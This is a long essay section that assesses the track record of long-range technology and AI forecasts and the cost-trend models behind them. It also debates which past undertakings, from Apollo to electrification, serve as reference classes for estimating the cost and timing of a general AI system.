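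*Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports, in a review of earlier work, that 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded by this rule, but only 14% of longer ones. Accuracy fell more than these rates suggest, because the margin grows with the horizon. The rule allows an error of a year and a half in a five-year forecast and six years in a twenty-year forecast. Fye and colleagues also removed forecasts of more than 20 years as outliers, so their 14% is weak evidence about a forecast as long as Mahoney's three decades.

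Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends had the highest success rate, but events that experts predicted were the most likely to happen eventually. Fye and colleagues therefore concluded that expert judgment is best for predicting whether something will happen, and numerical methods are best for predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late.

### The Army's 76%

Kott and Perconti, of the US Army Research Laboratory, reached a much more favorable result. They looked for works from the 1990s that described warfare in 2020 and found five suitable sources, including a novel by an Army intelligence officer. They took 81 statements from these sources, such as a prediction that a robotic ground vehicle would work as a scout. Ten senior Army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true).

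The average score was 0.76. Of the statements, 81% were at least half true, and 89% pointed to a promising line of research, whether or not anyone had finished the system.

These numbers are hard to compare with 14% because the scoring was more lenient. A technology counted if any country had a tested prototype, or if somebody offered it for sale, in 2020 or earlier. If a writer in 1995 predicted a device for 2020 and it appeared in 2005, Kott and Perconti would score the forecast as entirely true. It would fail under Fye's rule, which allows a 25-year forecast a margin of seven and a half years, because the device came fifteen years early.

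Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to judge. They removed the original writers' caveats, so "possible, if research goes well" became a plain prediction, which would tend to lower the score. On the other hand, the assessors worked for the organisation whose research such forecasts help to justify, and the study cannot count important technologies that none of the five sources mentioned. Kott and Perconti consider this last gap the most serious.

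Their comparison between technologies is more useful than the overall average. Statements about sensing, communication and command scored 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65. An older study found a similar pattern. In *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002), Richard Albright asked a panel to judge 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had called "very likely" by 2000. The panel judged fewer than half of the forecasts good and timely overall, but about 80% of those in computers and communications. Albright's explanation was that forecasters in 1967 could already extrapolate from a long record of falling computing costs. A general AI system is an information technology, but fully automating labour also requires machines that can do physical work, such as laying bricks and changing dressings.

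### Success at more than twenty years

Open Philanthropy paid for a follow-up to learn whether it could rely on long-range forecasts when deciding what to fund. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, applied the 30% rule to forecasts of ten years or more from 16 documents, most of them published between 1964 and 1990. The subjects included population and the economy as well as technology. Researchers extracted 769 forecasts and determined the outcomes of 435.

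| Horizon | Forecasts | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 47 | 34% |
| 11–20 years | 128 | 33% |
| More than 20 years | 260 | 36% |

Accuracy does not seem to decline at all for longer-range forecasts, but again the allowed error grows with the range. A 30-year forecast can miss by nine years in either direction and still count as correct. Read as a forecast of AGI in 2038, Mahoney's 2008 message would succeed under this rule if AGI arrived between 2029 and 2047. Most of the dates that other forecasters now give also fall in that window, so a success would be weak evidence for Mahoney's reasoning.

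The forecasting method seemed to matter more than how far ahead the forecast looked. Forecasts that extrapolated numerical trends succeeded 48% of the time, those from computer models 38%, and those from experts 16%. This ranking is fragile. Half of the successful trend forecasts came from a single NASA report, and without it the success rate falls to 37%. Nearly all the expert forecasts came from one 1964 RAND study, so the 16% mostly reflects one group of experts, who were also making some of the most ambitious predictions.

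Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, advised against drawing major conclusions from it, partly because Mullins treated every forecast as a prediction of when something would happen. For example, a 1980 American government report predicted a world population of 6.35 billion in 2000. The population was actually about 6.1 billion that year and passed 6.35 billion around three years later. That is a 4% error in the number of people or a three-year error in the date. Either description is reasonable for a quantity that rises steadily. But the oil price goes up and down, so the date it first reaches some level may have nothing to do with what the forecaster meant.

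### Vague wording and the choice of scorer

In Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, Luke Muehlhauser explains why he learned so little from studies of past forecasts. Many old forecasts are too vague to judge. In 1964, RAND experts expected automation to advance by 2000 from "menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". By 2000 a chess computer had beaten the world champion but no machine could run an office, and it is unclear from the forecast which of these matters. By contrast, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 is easy to check.

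Even precise forecasts seldom came with a probability, which makes their success rates hard to judge. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they claimed 50% confidence, but very overconfident if they claimed 95%. Success rates also depend on how hard the questions were. Anyone can build a good record by predicting that the population will grow, so a success rate means little unless we know how well a simple method would have done on the same questions.

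Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run Open Philanthropy, tried to avoid these problems by choosing forecasters who were famous for something else. His *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* covers predictions from the non-fiction of three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb Research, a small consultancy, searched about a third of that non-fiction and scored the predictions about events at least 30 years ahead. The published rates leave out ambiguous cases. The last two columns here give the rates with those cases counted as wrong and as right.

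| Writer | Correct | Incorrect | Ambiguous | Published rate | Ambiguous as wrong | Ambiguous as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% | 56% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% | 54% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% | 39% |

Asimov's score rises from about a third to more than half even though the judgment of each prediction stays the same. Most of the predictions also had no date, so Arb gave them the average time horizon of the same writer's dated predictions.

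Karnofsky called Asimov's record impressive and Heinlein's bad, and thought the three together were mediocre but far from hopeless. Asimov predicted in 1964 that by 2014 people would read documents and books on the screens of their phones, but he also predicted that ground vehicles would hover a foot or two above the road. Karnofsky argues that if writers guessing off the cuff can be right nearly half the time about hard questions, careful forecasts about AI are worth taking seriously.

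The programmer Dan Luu studied futurists from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found their record dismal. Luu scored the inventor Ray Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% and the physicist Michio Kaku's at 3%. According to *Linkpost Dan Luu futurist prediction methods and accuracy*, Luu sees this record as evidence against current efforts to plan for the distant future.

Kurzweil's measured accuracy depends heavily on who scores the predictions. Kurzweil counts 115 of 147 as correct and 12 more as "essentially correct", for a total of 86%, a figure the Lifeboat Foundation repeats. Volunteers who scored the predictions for 2009 found about as many true as false. For 2019, false predictions outnumbered true ones by almost three to one. The sets of predictions differ, which explains some of the variation, but hardly a range from 7% to 86%. Luu accuses Kurzweil of "rounding up" the facts, which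 is easy to do when a prediction says that some device will be in wide use.

*Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, a newer attempt by Spicer, used a language model to find and score Asimov's predictions in one newspaper article. The model gave the same score as Arb's human scorers on seven of the ten predictions that both had found. That overstates the agreement, because the model scored more harshly at first and Spicer adjusted its instructions to bring it closer to Arb. If scorers disagree on three predictions in ten, a difference between 35% and 45% may come only from using different scorers.

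Karnofsky and Luu also disagree about what a good rate would be, and neither has a simple method's score for comparison. Both records do show overconfidence. Muehlhauser took Kahn and Wiener's "very likely" to mean a probability of 90% to 95%. If so, at least 90 of their 100 innovations should have arrived, but fewer than 50 did. Readers have to guess how much confidence to place in an estimate with no stated range, like Mahoney's, and the record suggests that it should be low.

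### Politics over twenty-five years

The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these faults by writing the questions in advance. From the 1980s he asked experts for probabilities on questions with a fixed set of answers, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise, fall or stay the same, which let him compare their forecasts with random guessing. When Tetlock published the results in 2005, few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due. Muehlhauser looked up the scores and found that accuracy declined less than suggested by the often-quoted finding that it fell towards chance at five years.

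Tetlock and colleagues published results for the longer forecasts in 2023, in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. In 1988 and 1997, experts had given probabilities for events over the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists did better than other experts at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but no better at predicting which borders would change, even in the short run. Accuracy also fell faster for borders as the forecasts looked further ahead.

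Both subjects change slowly, so a forecaster who predicts no change has a good chance of being right. Building a bomb also takes a country years of visible work, which specialists can watch for. The study therefore shows that 25-year forecasts can contain real knowledge when the process is slow and people already understand its stages. It gives much less reason to trust forecasts about inventions whose design nobody knows.

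### Dates for human-level AI

AI researchers have been giving dates for human-level machines for more than fifty years. *What Do We Know about AI Timelines?* (Muehlhauser 2015) starts with a survey that the computer scientist Donald Michie published in 1973. Almost all the participants divided roughly evenly between estimates of 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. No such machine existed by 1993 or 2023, so about two thirds of them were too optimistic.

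Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected predictions about AI in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). Of the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI, more than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Armstrong and Sotala also reported that experts' dates were similar to non-experts', but AI Impacts later found a mistake in that comparison.

Muehlhauser suggests that forecasts cluster because people who have no idea how long a technology will take think less than 10 years is too soon without a clear path to it, and more than 50 seems overconfident, so they pick something in between. The dates Mahoney gave in 2008 and the OpenCog team gave in 2011 both fell in that range. In the data Muehlhauser looked at, the median forecast had moved back by about one year for every year that passed. The clustering makes widespread agreement on a wait of twenty or thirty years weak evidence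 for it, though such dates could still be right. About 70% of the individual predictions also came from three groups of people, who had often read each other's work.

Surveys of researchers are a better sample, and there are now enough of them to show how the answers have changed. In 2012–13, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked the 100 most-cited living AI scientists about a machine that could do most professions as well as a typical person. Katja Grace of AI Impacts and colleagues ran the later surveys, with a harder definition and many more respondents. They asked when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked a separate question about all occupations.

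| Survey | Even chance of human-level AI | Even chance that machines could do every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2050 | not asked |
| 2016 | 2061 | late 2130s |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT became widely known, the forecast date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. Such a large change in one year suggests the earlier forecasts had little basis.

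The 69-year gap between the last two columns in 2023 is stranger. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so nobody had both answers to compare. AI researchers' answers about tasks fit Mahoney's estimate of three decades, but their answers about occupations don't, and the question about occupations is nearer to what Mahoney estimated, which is the time needed to replace the whole workforce.

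### AI forecasts that have come due

None of those dates can be checked yet, but the surveyed researchers also forecast smaller steps. In 2016 their median date for AI writing good high-school essays was 2026, and language models could do it by 2023.

Forecasters who tried hard to be accurate made larger mistakes in the same direction. In August 2021 the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt arranged a contest with prizes for predicting scores on standard AI tests. One test, MATH, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and the best system at the time scored about 7% on it. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, but the actual score was 50.3%.

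The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger exercise in 2022, with 169 participants. About half were specialists in subjects such as AI and nuclear war, and the others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on questions about the next year or so. Four of the questions about AI had clear answers by the summer of 2025, and the institute checked what probability each group had given to the actual outcomes.

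| Result by mid-2025 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21% | 9% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects | 25% | 7% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 44% | 20% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 9% | 2% |

The superforecasters gave these outcomes an average probability of about 10%, and the specialists about 25%. One spell of fast progress raised all the scores, so the four misses are closer to a single mistake about how quickly AI would improve, and they count less against the forecasters than four independent mistakes would. The mistake was still important, and the superforecasters, who had the best general record, did worst. They usually start from how often something has happened before, and this progress had no precedent.

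Some forecasters did better. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, later a researcher at OpenAI, wrote a year-by-year account of AI up to 2026. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, says that a reader who overlooked the date might take it for a garbled but basically reasonable history. Scott Alexander, who wrote the post, was a sympathetic judge because he had worked with Kokotajlo on the sequel. Kokotajlo is also only one forecaster, picked out afterwards because his forecast looked good.

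Kokotajlo now runs the AI Futures Project, which revises its dates every few months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median for an "automated coder", an AI so good that a developer would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using it, from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. The project moved its dates slightly closer again in August, and much closer in November 2026. All the participating forecasters now think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows things down. Previously, even the forecaster with the earliest date gave it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company.

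A revised forecast may be better than the original because it uses more evidence, but nobody can score its accuracy until the event happens or the forecast date passes. Repeated revisions in one direction can be a sign of bias, because forecasters who can already tell that their next update will bring AGI closer should move their forecast now. The project's three updates in 2026 all went the same way, but this would happen by chance one time in four, and the revision before them went the other way, so the updates aren't enough to show a bias.

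Errors about AI have gone in both directions. Many of the researchers of 1973 and most published futurists expected too much too soon, while the forecasters of 2016 to 2022 expected too little progress on measurable tests. *Futurism's Track Record* suggests a similar pattern for technology in general. Educated opinion has nearly always underestimated what would become possible, while futurists have judged possibility better but tended to expect things too early. One explanation for both kinds of error is that test scores depend on a few things that were improving steadily, while replacing people at work also depends on many things that nobody was measuring. If so, the surprises of 2022 to 2025 do not prove that forecasts of full automation are also too late.

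### Extrapolating costs

Numerical trends did best in both of Mullins's studies, and cost is the quantity for which they have the longest records. Forecasters extrapolate it in two main ways. An experience curve, also called Wright's law, ties the unit cost to how much the industry has ever produced:

cost = a × (cumulative production)^(−b)

Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). If b is 0.32, the multiplier is 0.8, so a solar panel that costs $100 when the industry has made a million will cost $80 at two million and $64 at four million. The usual explanation is that producers learn from experience.

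The other way is to tie cost to the calendar, as in Moore's law:

cost = starting cost × e^(μt)

where t is the number of years and μ is the yearly change, negative if the cost is falling. When cumulative production grows by a steady percentage, the two formulas predict nearly the same thing, since a doubling of production then always takes the same number of years. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested both on past data and found that when one was too high, the other usually was too, by a similar amount. They part company if production suddenly speeds up or stops. Under Wright's law a government can make solar panels cheaper by buying more of them, while under Moore's law it only has to wait.

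Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how far to trust such trends. They treated the logarithm of the cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + noise

The drift μ is the long-term trend, and the noise is whatever good or bad luck the year brings. If a factory fire raises this year's price, next year's forecast starts from the higher price, and nothing pulls the cost back to the old line. Luck therefore accumulates. The expected squared error of a forecast, on the logarithmic scale, is

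K² × (m − 1) ÷ (m − 3) × (τ + τ² ÷ m)

Here K is the typical size of a year's noise, m is the number of years of past data used, and τ is the number of years ahead. The τ term in the last bracket reflects the noise that accumulates over the forecast period. The τ² ÷ m term arises because the forecaster must estimate the trend from a limited record, and a small error in the yearly rate compounds over a longer forecast. The two terms are equal when the forecast is as long as the record.

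Computing makes a good example, since Moravec, Mahoney and Cotra all relied on its getting cheaper. Suppose its price halves every two and a half years, which was Cotra's assumption. That makes μ about −0.28. Farmer and Lafond found that fast-improving technologies also have noisier prices, and their fitted line gives a K of 0.23 for this rate. Over 30 years the price halves twelve times, so it should fall by a factor of 4,096. The 90% range around that forecast comes from the same model:

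| Years ahead | Years of record | Expected fall | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 16-fold | 4 to 67 |
| 20 | 30 | 256-fold | 27 to 2,400 |
| 30 | 30 | 4,096-fold | 200 to 85,000 |
| 30 | 10 | 4,096-fold | 40 to 415,000 |
| 30 | 60 | 4,096-fold | 310 to 54,000 |

Based on a forecast from 30 years of data, computing that costs $1 million today should cost about $240 in 30 years, but it could easily cost $12 or $5,000. That range spans more than two orders of magnitude, even though this is one of the best-measured trends in technology. Doubling the record to 60 years narrows the range only a little, because more data improves the estimate of the trend but doesn't reduce random variation in future progress.

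Even this range is too narrow, because lucky years tend to follow lucky years. If that effect is as large as it is for transistor prices, the 30-year range widens to between 120 and 138,000.

The model worked well when Farmer and Lafond used it to forecast the prices of 53 technologies from past dates, using only earlier data. But they had started with 66 technologies and dropped 13, including nuclear power, because their improvement was too small or uncertain to be sure of. The first commercial nuclear power station opened in 1956, when solar cells cost $256 a watt. By 2013 solar modules cost 82 cents a watt, about 2,300 times less after inflation, while nuclear electricity had become two or three times more expensive. A forecaster in 1956 had no record for either technology and could not have known which one would improve enough to be included in the sample.

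### Experts against trend lines

Expert forecasts of energy costs have been both too high and too low. Farmer and Lafond report that, for decades, American forecasts of nuclear costs were too low by about a factor of three. Experts overestimated the cost of solar power.

Jing Meng and colleagues compared expert forecasts with trend lines in a 2021 paper in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They took six energy technologies whose costs experts had earlier been asked to predict, made forecasts from Wright's law and Moore's law using only the data available at the time, and checked both against actual costs in 2019. The trend lines did better overall, with middle values closer to the true cost and ranges that contained it more often. Almost all the forecasts of both kinds were still too high, because costs fell faster in the 2010s than before, probably helped by government support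 for clean energy.

The projections that governments and climate scientists used for solar power missed by more. Rupert Way and colleagues, including Farmer, examined 2,905 of them in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (2022). On average, the projections had solar costs falling by 2.6% a year from 2010 to 2020, and none had them falling by more than 6%. Costs actually fell by 15% a year. Over the decade they fell by 80% rather than the projected 23%, so a budget based on the average projection would have allowed almost four times the actual cost of solar power in 2020. The modellers had data on the earlier trend, but many either assumed it would soon slow down or set a minimum price that solar power later fell below.

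The hardware part of Mahoney's quadrillion may also be too high, but the comparison doesn't extend to the rest of the estimate. Prices per watt for solar modules go back to the 1950s. Nobody has a similar series for the cost of teaching a machine one person's job, which makes up most of Mahoney's total. Even if someone started collecting those prices now, the formula would need more than three years of them to give any answer. With four years of data and the same noise as in the computing example, the 90% range for a 30-year forecast would run from about 5,700 times too low to 5,700 times too high.

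## Which past undertakings a general AI system resembles

Overrun statistics and old forecasts can correct an estimate only after someone decides which past cases are comparable. This choice was easy in the episode that gave Daniel Kahneman the idea of correcting estimates this way. About fifty years ago, he was writing a school textbook with colleagues in Jerusalem and asked each of them to write down when they would finish. Every answer was between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the one member who knew of similar teams how those had done. As Kahneman recalls in an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), about 40% had never finished, and the others had taken at least seven years. Kahneman's team continued with the book and took eight years to finish it.

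The reference class for a textbook team is obviously other textbook teams. For a new film, Kahneman said, it could be the director's earlier films or other films of the same genre. He advised comparing the statistics of several classes. If they agree, the forecast is probably about right; otherwise, the forecaster needs to think further.

A general AI system belongs to many classes of undertaking, and estimates based on them differ by factors of thousands. Philosophers and forecasters call this the reference class problem. *Multitudinous outside views* illustrates it with the recent pandemic. Afterwards it was easy to name the class of diseases that would have given a good forecast, but that doesn't help anyone choose a class beforehand.

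### Four candidates

The table gives four classes that people could plausibly use for AGI. The dollar figures for the first are in recent prices.

| Class | Cost it suggests | Time it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| A state crash programme (Manhattan Project, Apollo) | $33 billion to $655 billion | 3½ to 8 years |
| A research goal with no known route | no total, only a yearly budget | decades or centuries |
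| A large software or construction project | the planners' estimate plus a typical overrun | the planners' schedule plus a typical delay |
| The spread of a general technology (railways, electricity) | several percent of output a year at the peak | 40 to 70 years |

The most popular comparisons are with two crash programmes, the Manhattan Project and Apollo. The Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009) examines both. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, equal to $22 billion in 2008 prices or roughly $33 billion now. An early estimate put the cost through 1944 at $148 million, about a fifteenth of the final cost. Part of the money paid for two ways of making the explosive material, because nobody knew which would work. The first test came three and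 a half years after President Roosevelt's tentative approval.

Apollo put people on the Moon eight years after Congress agreed to fund it. Its cost is hard to state, even though the programme is finished and its accounts are public. The Congressional Research Service gives $98 billion in 2008 prices, or about $150 billion now. Dreier's *A new accounting for Apollo* adds buildings, salaries and overheads, and adjusts for inflation with NASA's own price index. A later version of Dreier's figures puts the total at $298 billion in 2024 prices. A project that took the same share of today's larger American economy would cost $655 billion, more than four times the $150 billion figure.

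Most of Apollo's money went on reaching the Moon the first time. *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) puts spending up to the first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 prices. Mahoney, by contrast, estimates that the first general AI system would cost very little and that extending it to everybody's job would cost a huge amount. Apollo is therefore a poor guide to Mahoney's quadrillion-dollar estimate, which is also more than 1,500 times the highest estimate of Apollo's cost.

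Apollo is a better guide to the price of a first system, but companies have already matched its budget. The four largest American builders of data centres planned to spend about $650 billion in 2026 alone, as much as the whole Apollo programme scaled to today's economy. Some of that money goes to serving customers or to work unrelated to AI, but a lack of Apollo-sized funding no longer seems to be holding back a first general system.

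A government could still concentrate the money. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, calculate that 0.8% of the American economy, NASA's peak share in the Apollo years, would be $244 billion a year today. They estimate that a national project on that scale could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, two years ahead of the trend. That is about 10,000 times as many operations as GPT-4's training run used. At MIT FutureTech's 2026 price, the run would cost $210 billion. This price is believable for a very large training run, but we can't infer from it whether the result would be a general AI system.

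The people who ran Apollo knew more about what they needed than AGI researchers do. James Webb, who led NASA for most of the programme, insisted that the basic knowledge and technology for a Moon landing already existed. AI researchers disagree about whether that is true of AGI. Anyone who classes AGI with Apollo assumes that the remaining work is engineering, which is the main thing the comparison was supposed to help us judge.

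The Congressional Research Service points out two other advantages of the crash programmes: each had one clear goal, and the government was the only customer. American research on energy technology had neither advantage, because it had to produce energy that was secure, clean and cheap enough for private buyers, and these aims sometimes conflicted. It cost $118 billion in 2008 prices over 35 years, more than Apollo, and people generally consider it less successful. AGI lacks these advantages too, because its developers define it differently and most of its customers will be private.

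If nobody knows how to build AGI, it belongs with open research problems. Fusion power is partly such a problem, although researchers know that fusion occurs in the Sun. Comparing AGI with these problems doesn't yield a total cost, because sponsors fund the research year by year and can stop at any time. A discovery that takes 75 years at $10 billion a year costs $750 billion, but nobody could have put that figure in a proposal.

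The third class, large projects, gives a percentage to add to an existing estimate but not a starting price, so we can't use it to judge whether Goertzel's $25 million or Mahoney's quadrillion was more accurate.

### Railways and electricity

Full automation of labour looks most like the last class. Thousands of companies raised money for particular railway lines, with no budget for the railways as a whole, and many investors lost their money. In 1847, at the peak of Britain's railway boom, railway construction took about 7% of national income. The same share of world output today would be $8.8 trillion a year, more than thirteen times what the four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

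Electricity took a long time to spread even after it worked. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but electric motors didn't supply half the power in American factories until about 1920. Most American farms didn't get electricity until the 1930s or 1940s. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one big motor and kept the old shafts and belts. The larger gains came when they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the building around the work. Most owners wouldn't scrap a working factory to do that, so they waited until the old equipment wore out or they needed a new site.

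AI could spread faster, since a company can send a new model to all its customers in a day. But a hospital or a bank still has to reorganise its work around the model, and that kind of change took factories decades. AI construction is also starting to matter to the wider economy. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, by June 2026 the boom had doubled the share of American output spent on computing infrastructure.

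Compared with past undertakings such as railways and power grids, full automation in three decades looks fast, though possible. These undertakings are less useful for estimating the total cost, because they never replaced all human work and economists could add up their cost only afterwards.

### Davidson's attempt to date AGI

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson 2021), a report for Open Philanthropy, is the fullest attempt to use such classes for AGI. It defines AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any person, at no more than a person's cost. Davidson imagines somebody who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began as a field. Each year this person learns how much effort has gone into AI and that nobody has built AGI yet, but nothing about what the machines can do. Davidson asks when this person should expect AGI to arrive.

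Davidson began with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised for events whose causes are unknown. If something has failed to happen in n attempts, the rule gives the next attempt a 1 in n + 2 chance of success. After 64 years without AGI, it gives a chance of 1 in 66 for 2021 and 20% by 2036. But it also gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and 91% within the first ten. Anyone with experience of ambitious research would have been less confident of AGI by 1966.

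So Davidson replaced the 50% with a lower starting chance. If the chance in the first year was 1 in N, then after n years of failure the chance in the next year is

1 ÷ (N + n)

and the chance of success at some point in the next k years is

k ÷ (N + n + k − 1)

With N at 300, the 64 failures reduce the yearly chance from 1 in 300 to 1 in 364. The chance of AGI between 2021 and 2036 is then 16 ÷ 379, or 4.2%. The failures make little difference because someone who expected to wait centuries shouldn't be surprised by a wait of 64 years.

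Nearly everything depends on N, and Davidson used four reference classes to choose it. The third column below follows from the formula.

| Class | Chance in the first year | Chance by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a scientific field is trying to build | 1 in 3,000 to 1 in 50 | 0.5% to 12% | most informative |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | below 1 in 130 | below 8% | somewhat informative |
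| Transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020 | below 1 in 100, perhaps below 1 in 300 | below 9%, perhaps below 4% | weakly informative |
| Well-known mathematical conjectures | 1 in 170 | 6% | least informative |

The more relevant classes had worse data. For the first class, Davidson listed 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. The list leaves out fields that never succeeded, so Davidson also considered lower chances of success. The second class rests on only two inventions. The third is a check on the method. Scientists were trying to build about ten such technologies, and the formula would be flawed if it predicted that several would arrive every decade. The conjectures had by far the best data, collected by AI Impacts, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

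Davidson settled on 1 in 300, with a range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The central estimate for AGI by 2036 rises to 8% if each "attempt" is a fixed percentage increase in research effort instead of a calendar year, and to 15% if it is a fixed percentage increase in computing, because both were growing quickly. Combining the three versions, and keeping a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, gave 8% by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100. Davidson chose the weights by intuition and said other people would get different results.

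A commenter under *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, an illustrated guide to the method, called the method useless, arguing that AGI had no clear-cut "first trial" that could be given a sensible probability. Davidson's partial answer was that the formula is just one way to spread probability over a long wait, and that other ways give similar results if the inputs are similar. This defends the mathematics, but the inputs are still guesses.

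The more serious weakness, built into the thought experiment, is that the estimate doesn't take account of what developers achieve. At the end of 2020, the calendar version with N at 300 gave a 2.7% chance of AGI within ten years. At the end of 2026, if AGI hasn't arrived, it will give 2.6%, even though language models went from a curiosity to doing much of the programming at leading AI companies in those six years. The other two versions respond more, but only to how much effort developers put in, not to the results.

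Davidson knew this and offered the result as a starting point to adjust in light of other evidence. In the 2021 report, Davidson warned that its probabilities for the next few years were too high, because the best systems were nowhere near AGI. By 2026 they looked too low, because the best systems no longer seemed so far away. Most current forecasts fall between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and a forecaster who also accepts Davidson's 8% has to believe that what AI systems have done since 2020 is very strong evidence. That is reasonable, but the forecast then depends little on the reference classes.

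### Is AGI unique?

Bent Flyvbjerg has warned for years against treating a project as unique and ignoring past ones, as an AGI developer might. In *Uniqueness Bias*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2024) asked the managers of 219 completed IT projects to rate, from 1 to 10, how far they agreed that their project was unique and hard to compare with others. Each extra point was associated with a cost overrun about five percentage points higher. Projects rated 10 had a 37% risk of a cost overrun above 76%, compared with 1% for projects rated 1. (The coefficients printed in the paper give about 30% instead of 37%.) The researchers found no link between the ratings and delays.

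All 59 projects that scored 7 or more turned out to have precedents. One manager in the Czech Republic gave the highest score to a warehouse system that the same company was already running in nearly 1,000 other places.

The study can't show that believing a project is unique causes overruns. Managers answered after their projects had ended, and someone whose project has gone badly has a good reason to call it exceptional. Flyvbjerg and colleagues acknowledge this but think the belief mainly leads to the overruns rather than the reverse, partly because the managers' answers also correlated with features such as unknowns in the design.

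Another problem with their search for precedents matters more for AGI: everything has a precedent if it is described broadly enough. At a McKinsey conference for IT leaders, a participant proposed text messaging as a truly unique project. The group eventually decided that it wasn't, because the telegraph, the telephone and the fax machine came first. The inventors of texting might have learned from the telegraph that new forms of communication start slowly and then grow fast, but they would still have had to guess whether texting would do the same.

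Eliezer Yudkowsky had made this complaint years earlier, in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010). He accepts that students should predict when they will finish an essay from when they finished the last few, because each new essay is much like the earlier ones. Those who planned to finish ten days early typically finished one day early each time.

Yudkowsky argues that people pick the comparison for AI that gives the answer they want. One writer on the forum LessWrong had put the idea of self-improving AI in the class of beliefs that a new world is coming, none of which has come true. The economist Robin Hanson compared self-improving AI to the arrival of farming and industry, and predicted an economy that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky himself would choose the origin of life and the evolution of human intelligence. He calls this exchange "reference class tennis", since whatever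 happens, someone will be able to say afterwards that their class was the right one.

Hanson replied that he had never tried to end the discussion with his comparison, and had spent a long time on Yudkowsky's other arguments. He also thought that inside and outside views differed only in degree. An outside view relies on surface features that people have found useful many times, while an inside view needs longer chains of reasoning about hidden causes. This description is fair, and it explains why neither view can settle the matter here, since the surface features of AGI match too many things and nobody has tested the long chains of reasoning.

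In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo proposed dropping the term "outside view". He listed the things he had heard people call an outside view, including trends, expert surveys and the feeling that an idea sounds like science fiction. Cotra's model was on both that list and his list of inside views. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved an actual reference class, and that the rest relied on that method's good reputation. He gave Davidson's four classes as an example of proper use. A reviewer on the forum replied that people misuse plenty of good words, and that asking them what they mean would be enough.

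Flyvbjerg and Yudkowsky disagree less than their slogans suggest. Flyvbjerg's evidence comes from managers who overlooked projects almost identical to their own, and Yudkowsky would also tell those managers to base their estimates on the similar projects. He would use past cases when the new case differs from them no more than they differ from each other. The Czech warehouse easily meets this condition, but AGI doesn't meet it for any class in the table above. Those classes are therefore analogies, and their averages shouldn't be used directly as budget figures.

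### Choosing a better class

The reference class should also include failures. The Manhattan Project and Apollo come to mind because they worked, while few people remember the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, which the American government set up to back large energy projects and closed in 1986. Anyone who picks crash programmes from memory will therefore get a class with a success rate close to 100%. It would be fairer to choose the membership rule first, such as every government technology programme that cost more than a certain share of national output, and then look up the results.

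The past cases also have to cover the same kind of cost as the estimate. Goertzel's $25 million was for building a first system, so it should be compared with research projects. Electrification is a better comparison for Mahoney's quadrillion dollars, which was for replacing the workforce. People who find Mahoney's figure absurd next to the cost of Apollo are comparing the price of a whole industry with that of one machine.

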